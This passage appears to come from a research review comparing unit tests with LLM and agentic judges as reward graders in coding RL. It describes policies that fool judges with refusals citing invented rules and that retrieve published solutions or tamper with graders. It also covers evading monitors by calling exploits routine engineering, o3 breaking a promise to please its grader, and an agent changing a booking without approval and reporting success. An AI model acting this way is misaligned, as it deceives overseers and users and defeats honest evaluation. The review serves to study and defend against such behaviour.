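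Policies exploited judges only on hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. On such problems, a false reward is often the only reward in its group, so GRPO gives the rewarded attempt a large advantage. A judge that overrules failed tests would have most of its influence on the same kind of problem.

The researchers first had to fine-tune the policy on the patterns. Without that step, the patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 responses, and policies did not exploit the judge within 300 updates. A longer run or a more capable policy might still find the patterns.

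### A study in which the independent judge was fooled too

One way to detect exploitation is to have a better judge score the same work. If the training judge's scores rise while the better judge's fall, the policy is exploiting the training judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, Meta and Yale, March 2026) used this method and found a case where it fails.

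The researchers treated gpt-oss-120b as the gold-standard judge. It scored answers to general requests, such as writing an essay, from 0 to 9. They used about 164,000 of these scores to train smaller judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others, called reasoning judges, first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained three policies against the smaller judges and had the gold judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 separate requests.

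The table compares four of the training judges. Agreement is a statistic that would be 100 if a judge always matched the gold judge.

| Training judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Eventually fell |
| The same, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Eventually fell |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Eventually fell |
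| 8 billion, reasoning learned by imitation | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Policies exploited non-reasoning judges of every size. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge while their scores from the gold judge dropped. Larger judges only delayed this, and penalising the policy for drifting from its starting point didn't prevent it. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers was also a poor guide, since the second and fourth judges in the table agreed with it almost equally often.

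The gold scores of the policies trained with reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 updates and then quickly. When the researchers read 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same trick in all of them. The policy refused the request, cited a rule against it that didn't exist, and added text that praised the refusal. In one case, where a user had asked for 350 words on habits that lead to success, the gold judge accepted the invented rule as real and gave the refusal a 9.

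Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn against this trick, but the trick still worked. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which compared pairs of answers for a public benchmark. GPT-4.1 chose the policy's creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time, which placed the policy above Gemini 2.5.

The rising gold scores therefore show that a policy can find a weakness that several judges share, but they are not evidence that reasoning judges train better policies. The smaller judge may have picked up some of the gold judge's weaknesses by imitating it, but GPT-4.1 had no part in that training and the trick worked on it too.

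None of these judges could run anything, and a request for an essay has no correct output to compare against. An agentic judge of code would detect that a refusal leaves the bug in place. But it also reads code comments and documentation that the policy wrote, which can contain false claims about what the task requires.

### Judging a web page by using it

Qwen's work on web pages shows what changes when a judge observes a page's behaviour. The team first built a static judge, which reads a page's source code and screenshots and scores the page against a checklist averaging 25.9 items. The static judge ranked eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but agreed with them on only 34–41% of comparisons between pages. It also missed anything that appears only after a click, such as a menu or an error message on a form.

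*The Verification Horizon* describes an interactive judge that works as follows:

1. Software opens the page and extracts its structure, including its buttons and the keys it responds to. The system also turns the user's request into a checklist of critical requirements and details.
2. A model plans all the actions needed to test the page, such as clicking, scrolling, filling in a form and pressing keys.
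3. A server carries out the plan in a real browser. After each action it records the screen, changes in the page's structure, and any error messages.
4. A second model compares the recording and the source code with the checklist and gives a score.

The judge plans every action in advance because choosing them one at a time would take more compute and allow early mistakes to cause later ones. But this means it can't respond to anything unexpected. If a dialog box blocks the second click, the rest of the plan may test nothing.

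The team trained policies with this interactive judge and with two static ones. Under the static judges, the policy learned to write ever longer code for the page's styling and behaviour, which raised its scores. Code length stayed stable under the interactive judge, and test scores were higher. In a separate experiment, the team used the interactive judge to pick the best of four pages for further training, and the model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84.

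Extra code can make a page look more thorough to a model that reads it, but it doesn't make a broken button work. When the score depends on what happens after a click, the easiest way for the policy to raise it is often to build the feature. The policy could still fake the visible result, for example by showing a message that a form was saved without saving it. The judge would catch this only if its plan included reloading the page to look for the saved data. The judge also reads the source code, so long or persuasive code may still influence the score.

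### Monitoring how the policy obtains its passes

The finished program doesn't show how the policy produced it, so for software issues the Qwen team added a monitor that examines what the policy does during each rollout. The team had already removed later commits from the project history and blocked network access on tasks that didn't need it, but the policy still retrieved some form of the published solution in 4.32% of rollouts. Of those rollouts, 72.34% passed, compared with 59.99% of all rollouts.

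Attempts to tamper with the grading software were more common, at 8.25% of rollouts, but only 41.47% of those rollouts passed. The earlier precautions may have made tampering ineffective, or policies may have tried it mainly on tasks they couldn't solve.

The monitor records the policy's commands, network access, use of version control, opened and edited files, and final patch. It compares this record with a list of suspicious patterns, such as searching for the original pull request. Each entry specifies what counts as evidence, what the policy could learn from the behaviour, and how to respond. A match on a high-risk pattern lowers the reward.

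The team updates the list throughout training. At regular intervals, an agentic reviewer examines a sample of recent rollouts, mostly ones that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. The team adds any new, recurring shortcut it finds.

Across three versions of SWE-bench, passes obtained by shortcuts fell from 28.57% of rollouts to 0.56%, and clean passes rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. The total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so a developer looking only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the policy worse.

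However, a pass counts as clean if it doesn't trigger the monitor, and training penalised the policy for triggering it. A policy that had learned a shortcut missing from the list would get the same figures as one that had stopped cheating. This definition can also exaggerate the improvement, because a task counts as unsolved if the policy looked up the answer, even if it could have solved the task without help. Human review of a sample of the clean passes would help settle both questions.

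The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related check used in training a coding model. After a submission passes the tests, a model examines the submitted code and the verifier for signs of cheating. If it classifies the submission as a successful hack, the submission gets no reward. This is a published example of a model overruling test passes during training, although the model looks for cheating, not ordinary mistakes.

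### Training can make a policy more sensitive to its grader

The policies in Lyu and colleagues' experiments found flaws when they happened to produce the right pattern. A more capable policy might work out what its grader rewards and aim for that, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call *reward-seeking*. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a July paper from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, they tested whether it increases during reinforcement learning.

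Earlier work on OpenAI's o3 model found that explicit reasoning about graders became more common as training went on. But a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down. In tests designed to elicit such behaviour, two versions of o3 from different stages of training discussed the grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed and measured how its behaviour changed. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents stated that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies adopt whichever style they believe the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking. The documents included users' preferences because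 a model that learned only of the grader's preference might assume that users share it.

The researchers applied this method to four versions of o3 saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented EU law. Their behaviour changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader.

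In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

The evidence on how training changes reward-seeking comes from a single run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers did not train o3 against an agentic judge. If a policy trained against such a judge did become reward-seeking, it could deliberately try answers it expected the judge to accept. Its habits before training would then be a poor guide to which of the judge's flaws it would exploit.

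### Keeping the judge's workspace separate

Because an agentic judge runs the policy's code, the code may be able to interfere with the judge's files or tools. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark for long coding projects, guards against this by rebuilding each program from its source and running it under an account that can't write the reward or read the expected outputs. The benchmark also stops all the agent's processes before computing the reward.

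*sudo L7* (2026), another coding benchmark, runs its agentic grader in the coding agent's container, where the grader can easily inspect the finished project. The benchmark copies in the grading rubric only after the agent has stopped, restricts network access, and shows the grader what the agent changed, including any edits to the tests.

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much it helps to separate grading from the environment where the model works. They instructed strong models to cheat on 102 command-line tasks graded by scripts. Their system then moved grading to a separate environment that received only the expected output files. Finally, one model repeatedly looked for remaining exploits while another repaired them. The table shows how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated successfully.

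| State of the grader | Attacker hasn't seen the grading code | Attacker has read the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.5% | 82.4% |
| Separated | 19.9% | 89.9% |
| Separated and repaired | 7.8% | 49.3% |

Honest attempts succeeded about as often as before. But separation alone gave no protection against an attacker that knew how the grader worked, because the files the policy is supposed to submit can exploit a weak check. A policy in training doesn't normally see the grading code, but it gets information about the grader from thousands of rewards.

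The model in training may get additional information if the training system is carelessly designed. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a reinforcement learning system, found reference answers, rubrics and the names of hidden tests in feedback and error messages. The fix was to return only whether the work was correct, the score and some counts. The model should likewise not have access to a judge's written explanation.

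### Untrusted text and reproducible evidence

Anything the policy writes, including comments, documentation and the messages its program prints, could be an attempt to influence the judge. The judge should take the requirements from the issue and treat any other statement about them as a claim to check. Instructions alone won't ensure this, as Liu and colleagues found when their warnings failed.

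A stronger measure is to remove the text before the judge sees it. Lu, Mao and colleagues tested this at Tencent in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), using a four-billion-parameter policy and 256 tasks with exploitable graders. The table compares several responses to suspected exploits.

| Response to a suspected exploit | Rollouts that exploited the grader | New tasks solved at least once in eight attempts |
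|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalty from a model that reads the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Penalty from a model that reads only the code | 0.25% | 39.2% |
| Penalty based on checks of the code and its execution | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Repair of the grader, based on the same checks | 0.06% | 46.7% |

When the monitoring model read everything, including the policy's reasoning and code comments, the policy learned to describe its exploits as routine engineering, and the monitor soon caught fewer than 1% of them. The monitor was far harder to fool when it saw the code without the reasoning or comments. Removing that text isn't a complete defence, since names and strings in the code could still mislead the monitor. In *Gaia2* (2026), an agent learned to fill its answers with complicated code-like text, which overwhelmed the judge until the researchers added a separate check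 on style.

Persuading the judge is also less useful if an override requires evidence that the training program can reproduce, such as a counterexample. But the policy can still learn which faults the judge rarely tests for. *Multi-step SWE* makes this harder on its optimisation tasks by generating new inputs at grading time, so a program can't pass by storing the right outputs.

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), judges accepted 71.9% of incorrect answers when they saw only the question and a proposed answer, but 1.2% when they had to commit to their own answer first. A coding judge could similarly write down what the program should do, and some tests for it, before reading the patch. This would work less well where the issue allows several behaviours, because the judge might reject a patch for choosing a different behaviour from the one it wrote down.

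### Auditing with other judges and people

*No Free Checker* recommends scoring rollouts a second time with verifiers that the policy has never trained against. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of models to do this for medical and scientific questions. A stronger training judge reduced exploitation, but throughout training the panel still rejected some improvements the judge had credited.

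A panel can miss any weakness it shares with the training judge, as Liu and colleagues' gold judge did. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* also found errors that persisted with stronger judges and with groups of judges. An audit is more informative if it uses a different kind of evidence, such as new tests run on a clean copy or a human review of the patch.

People can review only a sample of overrides. If 1% of overrides reward a particular exploit, a reviewer who reads 100 at random has a 63% chance of seeing it, and one who reads 300 has a 95% chance. Choosing suspicious cases improves the odds. The Beam team looks for nearly identical patches that received different grades, since at least one of those grades is probably wrong.

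The audit should also use fresh cases. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), developers adjusted a judge until it agreed with people on 80% of a small set of examples, but it agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set.

### Updating the judge during training

Testing the judge before training can't reveal every flaw, because a policy finds new ones as it improves. *Avalon-M1* reports that rollouts revealed many kinds of reward flaw that code reviews had missed. *The Verification Horizon* concludes that developers have to keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

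Lu and colleagues do this for test-based graders. When a passing rollout looks like an exploit, the policy keeps its reward, so training creates no immediate incentive to hide the behavior. A repair model then proposes a change to the grader. The system adopts the change only if the task's requirements stay the same, the exploit no longer works, and known good solutions still pass. If the suspicious rollout was actually a valid solution, a change that blocks it should also block the known good solutions, so the system will reject the change. This safeguard is weaker for an unusual valid solution, because a change might block it while still passing the known ones.

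A developer could update an agentic judge in the same way, replaying old exploits and known correct patches after every change to its instructions. Once the developer fixes one flaw, the policy may start exploiting another. Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern in each of four runs and used exposure to predict which pattern the policy would exploit instead. Their predictions were correct in three runs, so the same calculation could help a developer decide which flaw to fix next.

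The developer can also keep training the judge. *VeriCUA* (2026) does this for agents that operate graphical software. Its judge gathers evidence from the running program and learns from cases where an executable check can show whether its verdict was right. A judge trained this way on repository tasks might become harder to fool, but it would also learn the mistakes in the projects' tests.

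## When judges have proved more reliable than tests, and when not

To find out whether a judge or a set of tests is right more often, a developer needs a standard independent of both. This is usually the judgment of people who read the code or decide whether they would merge it. The best result for judges so far comes from Guan and colleagues, whose reviewers nearly always sided with the judge when it disagreed with the grading script about a code fix. But studies differ in what they count as right. A maintainer who rejects a working patch for its style applies a stricter standard than a reviewer who checks only that the bug is gone, so the same grader can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

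### OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI used engineers to audit SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and both agents and engineers to audit SWE-Bench Pro in July. Leading models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter first reviewed each task's instructions, tests and attempted solutions by models. It flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI examined only those further.

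In the agent review, investigator agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could open the repository, run the tests and study how earlier attempts had failed. This access helped them tell which details a solver could infer from nearby code and which nobody could infer. After several independent investigations of each task, a researcher read the summaries and made the final judgment. The review marked 200 tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, as broken.

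In the human review, five experienced software engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the task description, the tests and the reference patch before looking at the automated analysis. They marked 249 tasks (34.1%) as broken.

If the engineers' verdicts are correct, the agent review missed at least 49 broken tasks. It seems to have raised few false alarms, since "not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any flagged task. Both reviews also categorized what was wrong with each task, and their categories overlapped in 74% of cases.

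The engineers and the agent review differed most on low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. This is probably because an overly strict test produces failed attempts that look correct, whereas a missing test leaves nothing to investigate. The filter also relied partly on failed attempts, so it may have overlooked more such tasks. A judge that grades rollouts would have the same difficulty. It can look for an unfair failure by starting from the failing test, but to find an undeserved pass it has to work out which test is missing.

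The audit is good evidence that agents can help find unreliable tests. The two reviews led OpenAI to withdraw its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. But the audit doesn't measure how well an agent could overrule tests on its own, because a researcher made the final decision in the agent review and the agents judged tasks rather than individual rollouts. Many patches for a task with an overly strict test still deserve to fail, and a judge would have to identify them.

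### What maintainers would merge

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with its own manual review. It used 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and three from Hypothesis, a Python testing tool. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR then reviewed 15 of the agent's patches and found none ready to merge. The table shows how many had each kind of fault.

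| Fault | 4 patches that passed the tests | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Poor or missing documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or typing problems | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems with code quality | 50% | 64% |

The test results matched the reviewers' judgments of whether the code did its job for 14 of the 15 patches. The tests wrongly passed one patch and wrongly failed none, so a judge that could overrule failures would have had nothing to correct. The other faults were about as common in patches that passed as in patches that failed, so the test results were almost no help in identifying them. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing patch ready to merge.

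These tasks were few, and they probably favoured the tests, because METR had chosen issues with many good tests and the issues were specific. One issue specifies the name and all three inputs of a function that cuts up text without splitting an emoji, so a solver who follows it can hardly fail the tests for choosing a different name.

For a larger study of SWE-bench Verified, METR (2026) recruited four maintainers of scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 patches that five models had written for 95 issues. Of these patches, 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. The study treated their decisions on whether to merge as the correct verdicts.

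The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches, which these projects had once merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 percentage points lower on average with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

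Some of these patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so the tests should have failed them. The maintainers rejected others for their style or for ignoring the project's conventions, though those patches may still solve the stated problem without breaking anything. A developer who wants the policy to write mergeable code needs a grader for quality as well as tests, which is a reason to add a judge's score to the reward. But rejections over style or conventions don't show that the tests were wrong about correctness. The maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the models had no chance to revise their work after a review.

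The tests seem more reliable when they fail a patch. Maintainers found that the tests had rejected valid patches on only one of the 27 issues they checked, whereas Aggarwal and Hu flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks for overly strict tests. With only 27 issues, however, the true rate could be as high as about 19%. The maintainers also used a different standard, since they didn't count a working patch that failed a narrow test as valid if they disliked its style. METR's three projects don't include Django, SymPy or pylint, where many of the known examples of narrow and wide tests come from.

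Even so, METR's result is a reason not to overrule failures on unaudited tasks, because if very few failed patches are correct, even a good judge may not meet the break-even condition.

### Mixing tests with other graders

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Cognition built around the maintainers' standard. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote its 150 tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The benchmark uses a different method to assess each quality that a maintainer would look for.

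| What FrontierCode checks | How it checks |
|---|---|
| Correct behaviour | Runs hidden tests |
| Correct behaviour where solutions vary widely | Has a model adapt the tests to the patch, then runs them |
| Existing behaviour, build and formatting | Runs the project's commands |
| The agent's own tests | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Size and scope of the change | Applies limits on files and lines, sometimes with a model's opinion |
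| Code quality | Has a model score the patch against written criteria |

The maintainers mark some criteria as blockers, meaning they would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. A patch that fails a blocker scores 0, and any other patch gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets.

One direct remedy for narrow tests is to adapt them. If an agent chooses a different function name from the one in the tests, a model edits the tests or the application code so that the two match, and the tests then determine the result. This is a smaller task for the model than giving a verdict. The model could still weaken a test while adapting it, as some judges in *UserSWE* did, and Cognition describes no safeguards against this like those Wu and colleagues used.

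The maintainers checked their grading criteria before using them, in ways that tests from a pull request normally are not checked. Each task's author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the original to see whether it would fail. Cognition's coding agent, Devin, looked for further ways to cheat, and a researcher reviewed every task.

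According to Lu and colleagues, FrontierCode's false positive rate, the share of incorrect solutions it accepts, is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. Elsewhere in the same announcement, the 81% refers to all misclassifications, including false rejections, and the comparison is with "other leading benchmarks". Cognition says only that it analysed agent trajectories. It doesn't state how many it analysed, or who decided which solutions were correct and by what standard.

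The figure is also the developer's own, and Cognition plans to keep the tasks private, so outsiders can't easily check it. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show how much the judges and adapted tests contributed, because tasks that maintainers spent 40 hours on would probably have fewer grading errors than tasks generated by a script, whatever the grading method.

One FrontierCode task shows how a quality standard can reject working code. The task is to add a function called `LOG_WARNING` that every warning in a C++ program should use. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of longer warnings and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is the same either way, but one blocker requires the whole message to go through the function. The maintainer has a good reason for this, because a later change to `LOG_WARNING` would otherwise affect only the first line. A policy that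 received 0 for this patch would learn the project's style but get no credit for correct behaviour.

### Detecting dishonest passes

Judges have a clearer advantage over tests in detecting whether the policy cheated. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard problems from programming contests. Each agent could read and edit the test script and most of the test cases, so it could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by changing the tests.

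To detect cheating, the researchers used held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and model judges. Each judge was a single model call, given the problem and the finished program but not the tests. The researchers then reviewed 27 suspicious cases by hand and treated their own decisions as the ground truth.

On problems with a clear statement, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case of cheating. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made no errors. But the 308 submissions used to compare the judges included only 12 cases of cheating, too few to rank the better judges. The researchers also checked only some of the submissions that no detector had flagged, so cases that every detector missed could have gone unnoticed.

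The held-out tests added little. Fourteen programs passed the visible tests and failed a held-out one. Seven of these involved cheating, and three used shortcuts that work only for some inputs. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. Three other programs with shortcuts passed every test, including the held-out ones.

But this comparison is only about cheating. GPT-5 correctly classified the four honest programs as legitimate attempts, and the held-out tests were also right to fail them, because they didn't meet the problem's requirements. If GPT-5's verdict had set the reward, the policy would have earned full marks for programs that don't work. A developer can avoid this by letting the judge reject programs that pass by cheating, while the tests continue to catch honest mistakes.

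Nine of the problems had faulty tests. In one, any pair of numbers that satisfies a rule should be correct, but for the input 1 the tests accept only (20250126, 1). OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of the nine, compared with one of the 145 clear problems. Tests that reject correct work can also lead an agent to cheat, at least when it can see them.

GPT-5 was less reliable as a judge of these problems, with two false alarms and two misses. In both misses, a test had a wrong expected answer and the program was written to produce it. GPT-5 hadn't seen the tests, so the program's answer looked like an honest mistake. An agentic judge that could open the test files would have had a better chance of noticing the cheating. But Gabor and colleagues expect cheating to be harder to detect in large codebases, and they cite a study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench than on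 contest problems.

### A counterexample that anyone can check

We can rely less on a judge's opinion if the judge can produce an input on which the program fails. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding*, trained an agent to look for such inputs by comparing two programs for the same contest problem. The agent runs both programs, studies the results, and submits a short program that generates an input. It receives a reward of 1 if the input is legal and the two outputs differ, 0 if the outputs are the same, and −1 if the input is illegal or missing.

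The researchers mainly used this verifier to choose the best of 64 programs. They ran every program on inputs the verifier generated. For each input, the programs that gave the most common output received a vote, and the program with the most votes won. On OJBench, a set of contest problems, the larger policy scored 37.1% when programs were chosen at random, 44.2% when the vote used randomly generated inputs, and 48.6% when it used the verifier's inputs. For the smaller policy, the verifier's inputs beat random ones by less than one point.

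Fixed tests served as the truth for those scores, so they can't show that the verifier is more reliable than the tests. A single case in the paper is more informative. The problem is to remove pairs of neighbouring numbers from a list, one pair at a time, so that the differences within the pairs add up to as much as possible. Two programs had passed all the benchmark's tests. The verifier then generated this list:

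98, 77, 2, 86, 25, 79, 96

One program answered 159 and the other 167. Removing 98 and 77, then 86 and 25, and then 2 and 79 gives 21 + 61 + 77 = 159. One of the seven numbers must remain, and it needs an even number of others on each side, so it has to be the first, third, fifth or seventh. The best totals for those positions are 157, 99, 122 and 159 respectively, so 167 is impossible. The second program did not enforce the rule that the numbers in a pair must be neighbours when they are removed.

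Anyone can confirm the correct answer in this case by repeating the arithmetic. Like the official passes that ARBITER overturned, the case shows that an agentic judge can correct a fixed set of tests. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Ma and colleagues don't count how many passing programs the verifier showed to be wrong.

Contest problems also suit this method unusually well. If a problem has one right answer, two different outputs prove that at least one program is wrong, but two patches for a GitHub issue can behave differently and both be correct.

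### Checking outcomes instead of implementations

Fixed checks are at their best when the result of the work can be read directly. *ThinkingBox*, a system from Microsoft, does this for office and customer-service tasks such as refunding part of an order. An agent talks to a simulated user and works with tools that change a database. Once the agent finishes, a program examines the final records. In Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, the reward is

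V = c₁ × c₂ × … × c_m

where each c is 1 if a particular check passes and 0 if it doesn't. One failed check therefore makes the whole reward 0. The checks look for required changes and also for harmful extra ones, such as an edit to another customer's record. On 30 of the 507 benchmark tasks, the agent's final message must also satisfy some yes-or-no criteria.

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller asks to move a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager to approve the change first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the model Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded the difference, closed the request and told the traveller that everything was done. A judge that saw only the conversation might well accept it, because it reads like good service, but the database shows the unauthorised change.

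The researchers trained this model with GRPO, using V as the reward. According to PyTorchKR's *ThinkingBox-Training 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, they chose 187 training tasks on which the untrained model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. They then ran the model 20 times on each of the 507 benchmark tasks, none of which were in the training set.

| Result | Before training | After 50 updates |
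|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 51.70% | 60.78% |
| Tasks solved in all 20 attempts | 38 | 107 |
| Tasks solved at least once | 453 | 446 |

The policy became more consistent but didn't learn to solve a wider range of tasks. On the hotel task, it didn't change the booking in any of the 20 attempts.

These checks test only outcomes, so the agent can look things up in any order and use any suitable combination of tools, provided that it leaves the right records. While building the benchmark, Li and colleagues removed tasks with ambiguous goals and any checks that depended on the sequence of tool calls. By contrast, the pylint test that imports `get_annotation` depends on how the code is organised. A test that runs pyreverse and looks for the type in the diagram file would be just as repeatable and would accept any working design.

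The nine-point gain is evidence that a policy can learn from such a reward, but not that the reward is more accurate than a judge, because the gain was measured with the same kind of checks and no second policy was trained with a judge for comparison. *OpenComputer* tests accuracy more directly, using human verdicts as the ground truth, and found that hand-written checks did better than a judge that relied on screenshots.

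Outcome checks are harder to write for code than for a booking. A booking leaves the database in one final state, and a program can compare all the relevant records with the expected ones. A patch determines what happens on every possible input, but tests can try only a few. The expected outcome also has to be right. Thinking Machines' *Putting Task Expertise into RL Achieves State-of-the-Art Performance on Text-to-SQL* describes training a model to write database queries, where the answer is easy to check, and still lists an expert-verified training set as one of its two crucial improvements.

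### Choosing a grader

No study has compared tests and agentic judges across all the conditions that affect their reliability, so the table below combines the results above with those on training and exploitation. "Experiment" marks a choice supported by a measured result, and "inference" marks one based on known errors of the tests or the judge. When a task's conditions favour different graders, the rows on training pressure deserve the most weight, because an error that the policy can learn to reproduce does more damage than an occasional one.

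| Condition | Situation | Grader it favours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task description | States the names and behaviour that the tests check | Tests | Experiment, but only 15 patches |
| Task description | Leaves those details open | A judge that may overrule a failure if a rewritten test passes | Inference |
| Outcome | Visible in final records or files | Fixed checks of the outcome | Experiment on computer tasks, inference for code |
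| Outcome | Visible only in use, as on a web page | A judge that operates the program | Experiment against judges that only read, inference against tests |
| Origin of the tests | Taken from a single pull request | Tests, with a judge for tasks that an audit has flagged | Inference |
| Origin of the tests | Written for grading and tried on alternative solutions | Tests | Inference |
| Judge strength | Finds counterexamples that the training program can rerun | A judge that may overrule a pass | Experiment on contest problems, inference for repositories |
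| Judge strength | Accepts too many wrong patches to meet the break-even condition | Tests | Inference from the arithmetic |
| Training pressure | None, because the judge only audits tasks beforehand | A judge, with a person making the final decision | Experiment |
| Training pressure | The policy cheats to pass the tests | Tests, with a judge that may veto a dishonest pass | Experiment, but only 12 cases of cheating |
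| Training pressure | The policy trains against the judge for many updates | Tests, or a judge whose evidence the training program can rerun | Experiment for judges that only read, inference for agentic judges |
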